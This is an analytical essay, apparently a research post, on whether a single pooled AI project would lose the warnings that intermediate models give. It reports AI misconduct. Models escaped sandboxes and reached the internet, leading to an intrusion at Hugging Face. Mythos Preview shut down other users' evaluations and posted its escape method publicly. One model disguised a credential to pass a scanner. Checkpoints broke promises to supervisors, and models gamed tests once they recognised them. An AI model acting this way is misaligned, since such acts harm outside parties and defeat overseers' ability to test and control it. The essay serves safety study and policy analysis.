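OpenAI wrote in a later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, that it used to expect human-level AI to arrive in one sudden moment, and had therefore treated its early model GPT-2 with outsized caution. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, and planned to make each one safe by learning from the one before. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, rejected this history, replying that the company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, so gradual deployment was hardly a new idea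 (Fortune, 2025).

MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, found OpenAI's message about the expected pace of progress confusing. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* asks what "continuous" progress means. This is a fair question, since progress that is gradual relative to compute can still be very sudden for the people living through it.

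OpenAI still defends gradual deployment, but the first stage now often happens inside the company, as with the model that worked for long periods. Its leaders also talk more about slowing down. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) call for an international organisation whose work could include coordinating a slowdown when safety and society need time to catch up. By September, Pachocki believed no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

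### Untrained models and secret models

A pooled project could deprive people of an intermediate model by going straight to a large run, or by training the intermediate model, learning from it and keeping it secret.

If a project never trains intermediate models, nobody can learn from them, although tests on checkpoints might replace some of the lost warning. If it trains them but keeps them secret, it can still test them, watch staff use them and study their misbehaviour, and it can share the results later. But outsiders who see only the final model see the same jump as if the earlier ones had never existed. Suppose a project triples its compute three times and publishes only the last model. By the earlier conversion, its researchers see three steps of 4 to 5 ECI points each, while the public sees a single step of about 14.

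Companies already hold back stronger models. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models. The 6.9-point gap between Anthropic's best internal and public models in November equals about six months of progress at the long-run rate, or less than four months at the company's recent pace. Pooling would therefore extend this practice, though a state project would have stronger reasons for secrecy and might have no products to sell.

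The table shows what each group would lose.

| Group | If the project never trains the intermediate model | If it trains the model but keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test scores near the danger level, and a weaker model on which to try out safeguards | Failures and abilities that only a large number of users would find |
| Governments | Time to prepare, and any evidence for slowing the project down | Little for officials inside the project, almost everything for other states and perhaps for legislators |
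| Outside researchers | A model to study | Access, unless the project invites them in |
| The public and software defenders | Time to adapt and to repair software | The same time, unless the project gives defenders early access |

Developers that keep a model secret lose a way to learn what it can do. Shah and colleagues point out that users together are likely to discover abilities that a company has missed in its own model. A secret model can also endanger people outside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the break-in at Hugging Face involved an internal model that the victim had no way of knowing about.

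Governments have little insight into AI models now. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models before release, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, it could not properly check the safeguards in GPT-5.5's final version, and the company did not have to follow AISI's advice. A government that ran a pooled project could give its own testers much better access, so governments are the only one of the four groups that might end up better informed.

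### Warnings that nobody acts on

All of this assumes that people respond to warnings, and the Hugging Face case gives reason to doubt that. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that a model was using the improvised channel and had reached the internet without permission. When the same activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't understand what it meant. They closed some of the gaps, rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests, and within days the models had found new ways out. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first sign and after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

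OpenAI published its lessons from the long-running model on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected the break-in to the company's own systems. OpenAI had not applied enough of what it had learned about monitoring such models to its hacking tests. Some employees of frontier companies told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

But people did act once the damage was visible. OpenAI delayed its training runs after an intrusion at another company, although it had failed to recognise the same behaviour in its own logs. This suggests that developers can easily overlook odd test results and small incidents, while a public failure with a victim is much harder to dismiss. A secret project would have fewer such public failures.

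Having more warnings also helps if people miss most of them. Suppose each intermediate model has only a 20% chance of producing a warning that changes anything. With four such models, the chance that at least one does is 59%, and with nine it is 87%. These figures assume the chances are independent. If developers ignore every warning for the same reason, such as fear of a rival, additional warnings won't help. People may also get used to warnings that aren't followed by harm.

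### What construction reveals

A very large training run needs very large buildings, which outsiders can see. Epoch AI tracks data centres with satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that cooling equipment is the main clue, because the chips produce so much heat that the machinery to remove it is hard to hide.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts estimate a building's computing capacity from an image. They count the cooling units and estimate each one's cooling capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. They then multiply the number of units by the capacity of each and divide by an allowance for other sources of heat, which gives the power that the computers use. They estimate computing capacity from that power and the likely type of chip. At one Google building in Nebraska,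 seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. An error of that size in a run's compute would shift the predicted capability by only one or two ECI points.

Data center construction would be an excellent early signal of a project that had to build new sites. The sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt after construction began. Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project would draw 7.4 gigawatts, roughly six times as much as the largest known site today. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, spreading the chips over several sites wouldn't hide them, because each site would still be too big to keep secret.

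However, as of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Satellite images also can't show who is using a building, and AI companies' contracts for renting compute are often secret.

Pooling existing chips is a bigger problem because the project doesn't need to build anything. The five largest sites listed in Epoch AI's *Data centers* together contain about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. Under the earlier efficiency assumptions, they could perform 3.3 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, about 66 times the total for Grok 4's training run, if someone could link them for a single run. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone could complete a run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about 50 days. The merger or law that created the project would be public, but the start of the run wouldn't have to be visible in satellite images.

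Construction also indicates only size. An observer can use it to put an upper limit on the size of a project's next run, but not to judge the project's methods. Counting cooling fans could not have revealed in advance that a model would disguise a credential to get past a scanner. OpenAI learned this only by letting its staff use the model.

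## Can tests during the run replace the missing models?

A large run passes through lower levels of capability before reaching its final one, and the project can save a checkpoint (a copy of the partly trained model) at any of them. Testers could study these checkpoints instead of the intermediate models that the project never trained. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing during training among companies' commitments. Anthropic already tests several checkpoints of each new model and considers the trend among them when judging the model's risks.

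Tests during the run can replace the missing models only if a half-trained large model resembles a fully trained smaller one. In pretraining, it mostly does. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues compared checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Regardless of size, models with the same perplexity were improving on much the same tokens, and perplexity predicted their scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Du and colleagues similarly found that models with equal loss get nearly equal scores.

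### A 100-day run

Suppose a project trains one model for 100 days at a constant speed, using ten times the compute of its best earlier model. By day 10, the new model has used as much compute as the earlier one did in total. It is still worse at that point, because it is almost three times as large and has been trained on only about a third as much text.

The Chinchilla law gives the day on which it catches up. Set the predecessor's reducible loss to 1. Under the 2022 constants, 0.452 of this comes from the model's limited size and 0.548 from the limited text. Ten times the compute multiplies both by 0.702, so the new model will finish with penalties of 0.317 and 0.385. Its size is the same from the first day, so the first penalty stays at 0.317 throughout. The second falls as the model sees more text. On day t, the new model's reducible loss is

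0.317 + 0.385 × (t/100)^(−0.28)

This equals 1 when t is 12.9, so the new model matches its predecessor on about day 13. The corrected constants give day 14. The predecessor's size doesn't affect the answer. The project then has about 87 days to test the model as it makes a gain that would otherwise take 17 months of growth in compute, or eight months of combined progress in compute and methods. If the run had a hundred times the predecessor's compute, the new model would catch up on about day 2.

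Progress is also fastest just after that point. The table splits the remaining gain into five equal steps, using the earlier rate of 9 or 10 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute. It assumes the project finishes and post-trains a copy of the model at each step.

| Day | Compute used (predecessor = 1) | ECI points above the predecessor | Days until the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.3 | 0 | 6 |
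| 19 | 1.9 | 2 | 9 |
| 28 | 2.8 | 4 | 14 |
| 42 | 4.2 | 6 | 22 |
| 64 | 6.4 | 8 | 36 |
| 100 | 10 | 9–10 | – |

Four record-setting models came out between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, roughly six weeks apart. The example covers a similar distance, and the models that would take their place arrive on days 19, 28, 42 and 64.

### Why a checkpoint looks weaker than the finished model

The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the model's parameters. Developers keep it high for much of a run so the model learns quickly, then lower it so the model settles into a good solution instead of repeatedly overshooting. When the rate comes down, the loss drops suddenly. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) derives this drop from mathematical theory and finds that it closely matches real training curves.

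A checkpoint saved before the learning rate drops therefore understates what the model has learned. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to complete runs, so day 13 is when a finished copy would match the predecessor. The unfinished checkpoint would take longer. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how to choose training data with small experiments, leaves unfinished checkpoints out of its forecasts for this reason. Allowing for the learning rate would have made the formula more complicated and required more training runs.

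A raw checkpoint has also had no post-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites 2023 estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. By the earlier conversion, that is roughly 7 to 12 ECI points, about as much as the whole gain from the run. Reasoning models have since raised the figure, with o3 scoring 22 points above GPT-4o at about the same pretraining loss. Testing a raw checkpoint on hacking tasks would therefore show very little about how well the finished model could hack.

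The limit on how much text a model can produce during a test also affects the result. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete outside testers' simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. According to Anthropic, the model's performance was still improving when it reached the text limit. The testers' results were therefore a lower bound on its ability.

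Post-training can change a model's behaviour as well as its skill. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined an early and a late checkpoint from the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable, both taken before any safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents claiming that the automated grader rewards finishing the task, and another copy on documents claiming that it rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

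The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. Over one training run, the model's behavior came to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. A tester who saw only the early checkpoint would have had little reason to expect this change.

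### Finishing a copy early

A project can correct for the learning rate with a branch run, in which it copies the current checkpoint, lowers the copy's learning rate to zero over a short stretch of further training, and tests the result. The original run continues at the full rate.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) shows that this barely reduces quality. Models that kept a constant learning rate for most of the run and lowered it over the last 20% of steps reached almost exactly the same loss as models trained the usual way, with the rate lowered gradually over the whole run. In a longer run, on 20 billion tokens, lowering the rate over only the last 5% of steps did nearly as well. The run in the example would use about 20,000 times as much text, so the best length for its branches is uncertain.

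The project would need about 33 days of its full computing power to finish a copy for each of the five dates before day 100 if each branch takes 20% of the steps up to its date, or about 8 days if 5% is enough. It could run the branches on separate chips, but a small cluster would be slow. With a tenth as many chips as the main run, the copy for day 28 would be ready on about day 78 if its branch takes 20% of the steps, or day 41 if it takes 5%.

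After finishing a copy, the project would have to post-train it, most simply by reusing the recipe from its last model. The result would be a complete intermediate model that staff could use, outside researchers could study, and software defenders could have before the main run ended. So a project can do one very large run without skipping the intermediate models, if it is willing to use the extra compute and give other people access to the copies.

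### Pausing the run

The main run continues while the project tests each finished copy. If thorough testing takes three weeks, the results for the day-13 copy arrive on day 34, when the model in training has already made about half of its total gain. The project may then learn that the copy needs better safeguards when the model in training is already about 5 ECI points stronger.

Pausing solves this, and it is technically simple because training can resume from a saved checkpoint. Five three-week pauses would stretch the run from 100 days to 205, or nearly seven months. That is close to the eight months the same progress would normally take. During the pauses, the project could use the chips for the branch runs, post-training and experiments. The main drawback is the delay, which the project's leaders may be unwilling to accept if they fear a foreign rival.

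A pause is useful only if the tests are ready. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry guide from the Frontier Model Forum, recommends preparing staff and resources in advance and keeping testers separate from the team building the model. Preparing is harder when the next model is much stronger, because it may get nearly everything right on tests written for its predecessor. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview, which reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on noisy trends and on the opinions of staff who had used the model.

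### Forecasts from a series of small models

A project can also forecast the final result before the large run begins, from a series of small models trained with the same recipe.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast a larger model's task performance from 16 small models that together used 3.2% of its compute. They predicted loss first, then accuracy. The error on MMLU, the exam benchmark, was 1.3%. Other tasks were harder to predict because scores varied from one checkpoint to the next. Testers of a large run would have the same difficulty, and could reduce it by testing several neighbouring checkpoints. In the 100-day example, a series of small models of this relative size would use about three days of the project's compute.

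*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) forecasts the test scores of a model with 70 billion parameters. The method groups test questions by how their scores change as models grow. The forecasts were off by 1.55 percentage points on average and 2.68 at most. Older methods were about as accurate on some benchmarks, but two of them missed by more than 3 points on hard maths and exam questions.

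These errors are small compared with the gain a tenfold run would probably bring. The forecasts have the limits described earlier, above all that small models must already show some of the skill. But the project can extend the series during the large run, because each finished branch adds a much larger model. On day 42, the final model has only 2.4 times the compute of the newest branch, so little extrapolation remains. If the branches for days 19 and 28 score well above the original forecast, the project learns that the forecast was too low while it can still stop the run.

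### What tests missed in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer using tests during training to prepare for an unusually strong model. The testing worked in that early signs suggested the model would be very capable in general, so Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before letting staff use it widely.

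The tests gave a poor idea of how much damage the model could do. After staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, a simulated user told it to break out of a secure test computer and contact the researcher. It did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites.

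Anthropic says it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. It had seen similar but milder behaviour during training, but could not tell how it would carry over to real work. Its automated tests could not reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened. The company also found errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation while developing the model.

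Mythos Preview was less inclined to misbehave than Claude Opus 4.6 in every test that isolated this tendency. But it was more dangerous, because it was more capable and because staff trusted it with harder work and supervised it less. Developers can measure a model's tendencies by testing checkpoints, but they can't easily use those tests to predict what people will trust the model to do. A much stronger model from a pooled project could surprise its developers in the same way.

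After the incidents, Anthropic changed how it trained the model, and it saw no equally severe misbehaviour in the final version. OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's failures and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. A model with this ability may behave well in tests and differently in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned that it was in a test.

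Researchers disagree about how fast a model's ability to recognize tests grows with its size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it grows steadily, following a power law, across four families of models. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) notes that the earlier study typically covered only one or two sizes per family. It also found that the signal is clearest in the late layers of small models and the early layers of larger ones. A detector that works on a small model might therefore fail on a large one because it reads the wrong layers.

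*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that models get only slightly better at recognizing tests as they get larger. It scored open models on how well they could tell test transcripts from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, and people scored 0.819. Ten times as many parameters added about 0.07 to the score, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. A run with ten times the compute would produce a model less than three times as large, so by this estimate the increase in size alone would add only about 0.03.

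Reinforcement learning seems to matter more. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that this might be such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because on one test the model thought about oversight more often while its reasoning stayed about the same length. A pooled project that put its extra compute into reinforcement learning would therefore have more reason to worry than one that only enlarged pretraining.

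Later safety training did not reliably remove this kind of reasoning. The share of answers that mentioned grading or oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. On a test that tempted the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour almost disappeared. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had become more honest or had just stopped writing down such thoughts.

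Anthropic's newest models show more awareness of being tested than their predecessors. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the company's figures for how often a model privately treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of test transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 did so in 36%, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The earlier Mythos 5 showed no dramatic increase over the models before it, though its awareness was already high. The different measures of awareness agreed only weakly, so small differences between models may not mean much.

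Evaluation awareness has increased in Chinese models too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. As o3 became more aware of being tested, its rate of misbehaviour on the same kinds of tests rose and fell without a clear trend. When Anthropic partly suppressed Mythos 5's internal signs of this awareness, the model's behaviour generally changed little.

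*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when they suspect a test would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

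Claude Fable 5.2 seems to react more strongly than Fable 5.1 to being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave both models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative because it came from a few days' work.

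The two findings may be compatible, because a line about measuring behaviour also gives the model a clue about the test's purpose. A model that guesses the purpose correctly could look safer than it is, while one that guesses wrongly could look more dangerous. A model that went from guessing wrongly to guessing correctly would then get better test results even if its behaviour in real use did not improve. Fable 5.2 came out only three months after Fable 5.1, so a model's sensitivity to tests can change a great deal in one ordinary step. In a much larger step, it could change without any intermediate model in which to detect the change.

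### Relying on internal tests alone

The best remedies for evaluation awareness need records of real use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed the least awareness in tests built from real sessions with Anthropic's coding tool. OpenAI has found blind spots in its other tests by using Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model in place of the old one. A pooled project would inherit such records from the companies it absorbed, but they would show what people asked of weaker models. Mythos Preview caused trouble partly because staff gave it work they would not have given its predecessors.

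Anthropic's confidence in its tests also depends on having released similar models before. It trusted its assessment of Mythos 5 partly because earlier Claude models had behaved in use much as the tests predicted. The company thought a dramatic change was unlikely between two models as similar as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still names two limits of the assessment: abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes.

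A pooled project that went straight to a run ten times as large could not make the argument from similarity. Its checkpoint tests could still give a good estimate of skills the project already knew how to measure, provided it finished training and post-trained a copy of each checkpoint. The tests would be much weaker evidence that the model was safe to use, because no similar model would have shown whether good behaviour in tests carried over to real work. To get that evidence, the project would have to pause the run and let people use one of the finished copies for a while before continuing.

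## Would a single project scale more carefully than competing companies?

Pausing a training run so that people can use the half-trained model delays the finished model. Whether a pooled project would pause depends on what its leaders want and which rivals they fear. Defenders of centralization expect the leaders to pause, because no domestic rival could overtake them. Critics reply that rivalry with China would replace domestic rivalry, and that fewer outsiders would be able to notice a single project's mistakes.

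Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single project with several competing ones in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define centralizing as merging all the western projects that aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), or closing all but the leading one. They call the overall effect of centralizing very unclear, but their tentative best guess is that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power.

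### Spending a lead

Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all been within a few months of each other in capability. A company that stops for three months to study a model can therefore fall behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this a central argument for a state project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that developers may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, but that competing companies would have to coordinate to do so, while a single project could decide to do it alone.

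Pooling would also lengthen the lead. By the earlier conversion, combining five developers' chips adds about four months of progress. The five three-week pauses in the 100-day example run take three and a half months. A pooled project could therefore include all five pauses and still reach the same level about as soon as the largest company would have alone.

It might not want to, though. Suppose an intermediate model would cut the chance of a disastrous failure from 10% to 6% but delay the final model by three months, and the leaders think losing the race would be half as bad as the disaster. The intermediate model is worth the delay only if the delay raises their chance of losing by less than 8 percentage points. The delay would almost certainly raise it by more than that for a company whose nearest rival is one month behind, but it would not for a project whose nearest rival is two years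 behind. If the leaders think losing would be twice as bad as the disaster, the limit falls to 2 points.

Centralization removes the nearest rivals, so the project is less likely to lose its lead if it delays. But the remaining rival is a foreign state, and losing to it would probably seem much worse to a government than losing to another company would seem to a company's owners.

Hadshar and Davidson agree that one project would reduce racing among western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other. The realistic alternative to a single project may also be better than today's competition, since governments could regulate separate companies, and the companies could agree to pace themselves.

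### Rivalry with China

A larger American lead gives the United States less reason to hurry, so pooling could reduce racing with China. It would speed up American development at first, but the project could go slowly later. Forethought lists several effects that could offset this. China might respond by centralizing too, and might do it faster. It might also try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy might slow the American project. Hadshar and Davidson say the net effect is unclear, but their best guess is that racing would intensify.

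They also point out that the reason for creating a project affects what it can do later. If its founders justified it as a way to beat China, officials would find it politically harder to stop it at a crucial moment, even if it had a larger lead than the separate companies would have had.

The size of China's response would depend partly on its chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that China would keep about 12% of the world's AI compute through 2027 and move it towards a single national effort. An American project that controlled half of the world total would have about four times as much compute as China. By the earlier conversion, that is worth about five months of progress. If the project paused for longer than that in total, it would need better methods or mistakes by its rival to stay ahead. The projection dates from April 2025, so it is a rough guide to the present balance.

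American officials have so far described a national project mostly in terms of speed. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that the commission recommending one to Congress in 2024 wanted a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A project with that mandate would probably have to promise results by certain dates. If it fell behind schedule, intermediate models would be easy to drop, because the final model can be trained without them.

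Aschenbrenner wants the project to be able to slow down, but he also wants it to use every available chip and build AGI fast. In his own example of the conflict, ambiguous safety measurements suggest delaying the next training run by three months, while according to new intelligence reports, China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he claims that startups would handle it worse, and that a state project is coming by 2027 or 2028 regardless of whether people want it.

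### The slowdown in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has an ending in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, decides to develop AI more cautiously and then takes over its rivals' compute. OpenBrain's strongest model, Agent-4, appears to be working against the company. In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain investigates, shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker model, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read.

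The consolidation happens only in November. OpenBrain has just spent a month training a less capable model, its Chinese rival is at most two months behind, and OpenBrain needs to protect its lead. The president uses the Defense Production Act (which lets the government direct private industry for national defence) to effectively close the AGI projects of the five companies behind OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. By the earlier conversion, the increase is worth about three months, slightly more than the lead OpenBrain had put at risk.

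In *AI 2027*, the decision to be careful comes before the pooling, and the pooled compute then makes that caution feasible. The same compute could as easily have been used to go faster. In August, the White House had already planned the same transfer of data centres to win the race if America's lead came under threat. The decision to slow down was also narrow, since a single changed vote would have produced a tie.

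Even after the slowdown, the models improve very quickly. Safer-1 makes AI research about 20 times as fast, and by February 2028 Safer-3 makes it 200 times as fast. China draws level in December 2027, and OpenBrain regains the lead only because it has five times the compute. The scenario's creators prefer slowing down to racing, but they say this ending is not a recommendation and that they don't endorse many of the choices in it.

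The vote works because OpenBrain is well ahead of every other American company. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and describes a new scenario in which two strong rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. In that scenario, a vote inside one company would do little to slow the others, which makes the case for centralization stronger than in the original story.

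### A slower project could still take larger steps

Some critics think a single project would be slower whatever its leaders wanted. In a LessWrong response to *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one critic (identified by another commenter as John Wentworth) argued that centralization would "massively slow down" progress and that this was the most important consideration. He cited nuclear fusion, writing that many projects were learning quickly in the 1960s until the field centralized and progress slowed to a crawl.

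His explanation is especially relevant to a pooled training run. One group of researchers used scaling laws for tokamaks, ring-shaped fusion machines, to argue for building one very large tokamak instead of many small devices. In his account, this group won most of the government money for about half a century, and better designs may have gone undiscovered. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that fusion first needed better magnets, materials and electronics. On that view, the field may have centralized because fusion was hard, rather than the other way round.

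If Wentworth is right about fusion, centralization slowed the field and made each step larger. A pooled AI project could do the same. People who want more time before very capable AI arrives would welcome the delay, but they would also get fewer intermediate models to learn from. Davidson accepted that slower progress could count in favour of centralization, but he did not want bureaucracy to be the cause, because it would also make safety work less competent.

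Xavier_ORourke made a similar prediction in an Effective Altruism Forum comment on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. He expected consolidation to slow progress even with the extra compute, because an AI project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, debugging and which research to pursue. When several companies compete, the best-run one determines the rate of progress, and a country's only project would probably be run less well than that company. Hadshar tentatively agreed, but said she might change her mind if the central project had much more compute than any company.

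Companies also need something to sell, which gives them a reason to take small steps that a state project would lack. Each of Anthropic's three Fable releases in 2026 was an intermediate model that the public could use, and a company that skipped one would have risked losing customers to a competitor. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project would have no competitive reason to sell its most advanced systems. It would lose little by skipping intermediate products, so competition may keep steps small even while it pushes developers to move faster.

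### One authority that can stop a run

With five companies, scaling stops after a warning only if all five decide to stop. Suppose each has an 80% chance of stopping when it sees evidence that the next model would be dangerous. If the decisions are independent, all five stop only 33% of the time, while a single project with the same chance of stopping does so 80% of the time. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided forum post about the dangers of a single project, says that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

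The number of projects also affects the chance of a disaster. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster with its next model, the chance that at least one of them does is 23%. A single project with the same risk per model has a 5% chance. But if that project takes a much larger step than the companies would have, its risk will be higher. In this example, the single project is safer unless the larger step raises its risk from 5% to more than about 23%.

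Several developers are better than one at noticing a danger, because one may spot a problem that the others miss. Developers train their models differently, so a method that fails at one company may work at another. In a single project, a wrong belief about safety would affect the only frontier model, and nobody outside the project would have a comparable model to test it on.

Aschenbrenner defends a single authority on other grounds. He expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to be the most powerful weapon in existence, and doesn't think any chief executive should command it. Governments have constitutions, courts and a military trained to refuse illegal orders, which he believes have restrained power for centuries. He says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

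Gibbons shares the worry about chief executives but points out that nuclear weapons have a similar problem. The US president alone can order a launch, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. A state project could therefore move dangerous decisions from several executives to one official without adding scrutiny.

This is close to Hadshar and Davidson's main objection. A central project would have more resources than any company and closer ties to the government, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Its leaders might secretly train its models to serve them, and at worst a small group could use those models to seize permanent power. Lawmakers could impose checks and balances, but the project could abandon these more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan robust enough to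 prevent this.

They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on how they weigh the risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many other researchers do. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher could accept their analysis of power and still prefer a single project, if it would be more careful.

### Security and secrecy

A project's lead is worth little if a rival can steal its model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for securing a national effort, states that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. It also warns that setting up a national project would not be easy. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't withstand the full force of a state's spies. He considers this reason enough for a government project, because he believes only the state can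 provide the vetting, secure buildings and physical protection needed.

With several companies, a thief needs to break into only one. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of having its best model stolen, the chance that at least one does is 41%. A single project would be safer if its own risk were below 41%. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a central project would be harder to steal from, but they think rivals would also try harder and might attack earlier. They believe the government could instead secure several companies or require them to secure themselves.

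The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to keep secrets, even for a state at war. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* reports at least three successful Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States.

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to object. According to an opinion piece from Common Dreams, wartime secrecy suppressed the dissent of atomic scientists, and work on the bomb continued after the threat of a German one had largely faded. Something similar could happen in an AI project if only a few people knew both what the newest model could do and how far behind the foreign rival was. Staff who thought there was time for another intermediate model might be unable to check.

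A secret project would probably also invite fewer independent testers. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face intrusion because the victim was another company and the incident became public. The official running a secret project could choose who investigates its failures or prevent any investigation.

### Pooling safety staff and findings

Companies keep much of their research private, so several may study the same problem separately, or one may lack a safeguard that another has. A merged project could let all their safety researchers share findings and work on the strongest model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers after the vote, which makes its safety team five times as large and reduces groupthink. Hundreds more join within the next few months.

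Putting people in one organisation doesn't guarantee that they learn from each other. OpenAI failed to apply enough of what one team had learned from a long-running model to another team's hacking tests. A merger of five companies would face this problem on a larger scale, and many findings would probably be available only to people with the right clearance.

Competition can also encourage safety work. Hadshar and Davidson list three ways: companies may scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. They don't know whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to cut corners. Customer demand is probably the weakest of the three, because customers can see whether a model deletes their files but have little way to judge how it would behave in untested situations.

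### Calls to nationalize AI companies

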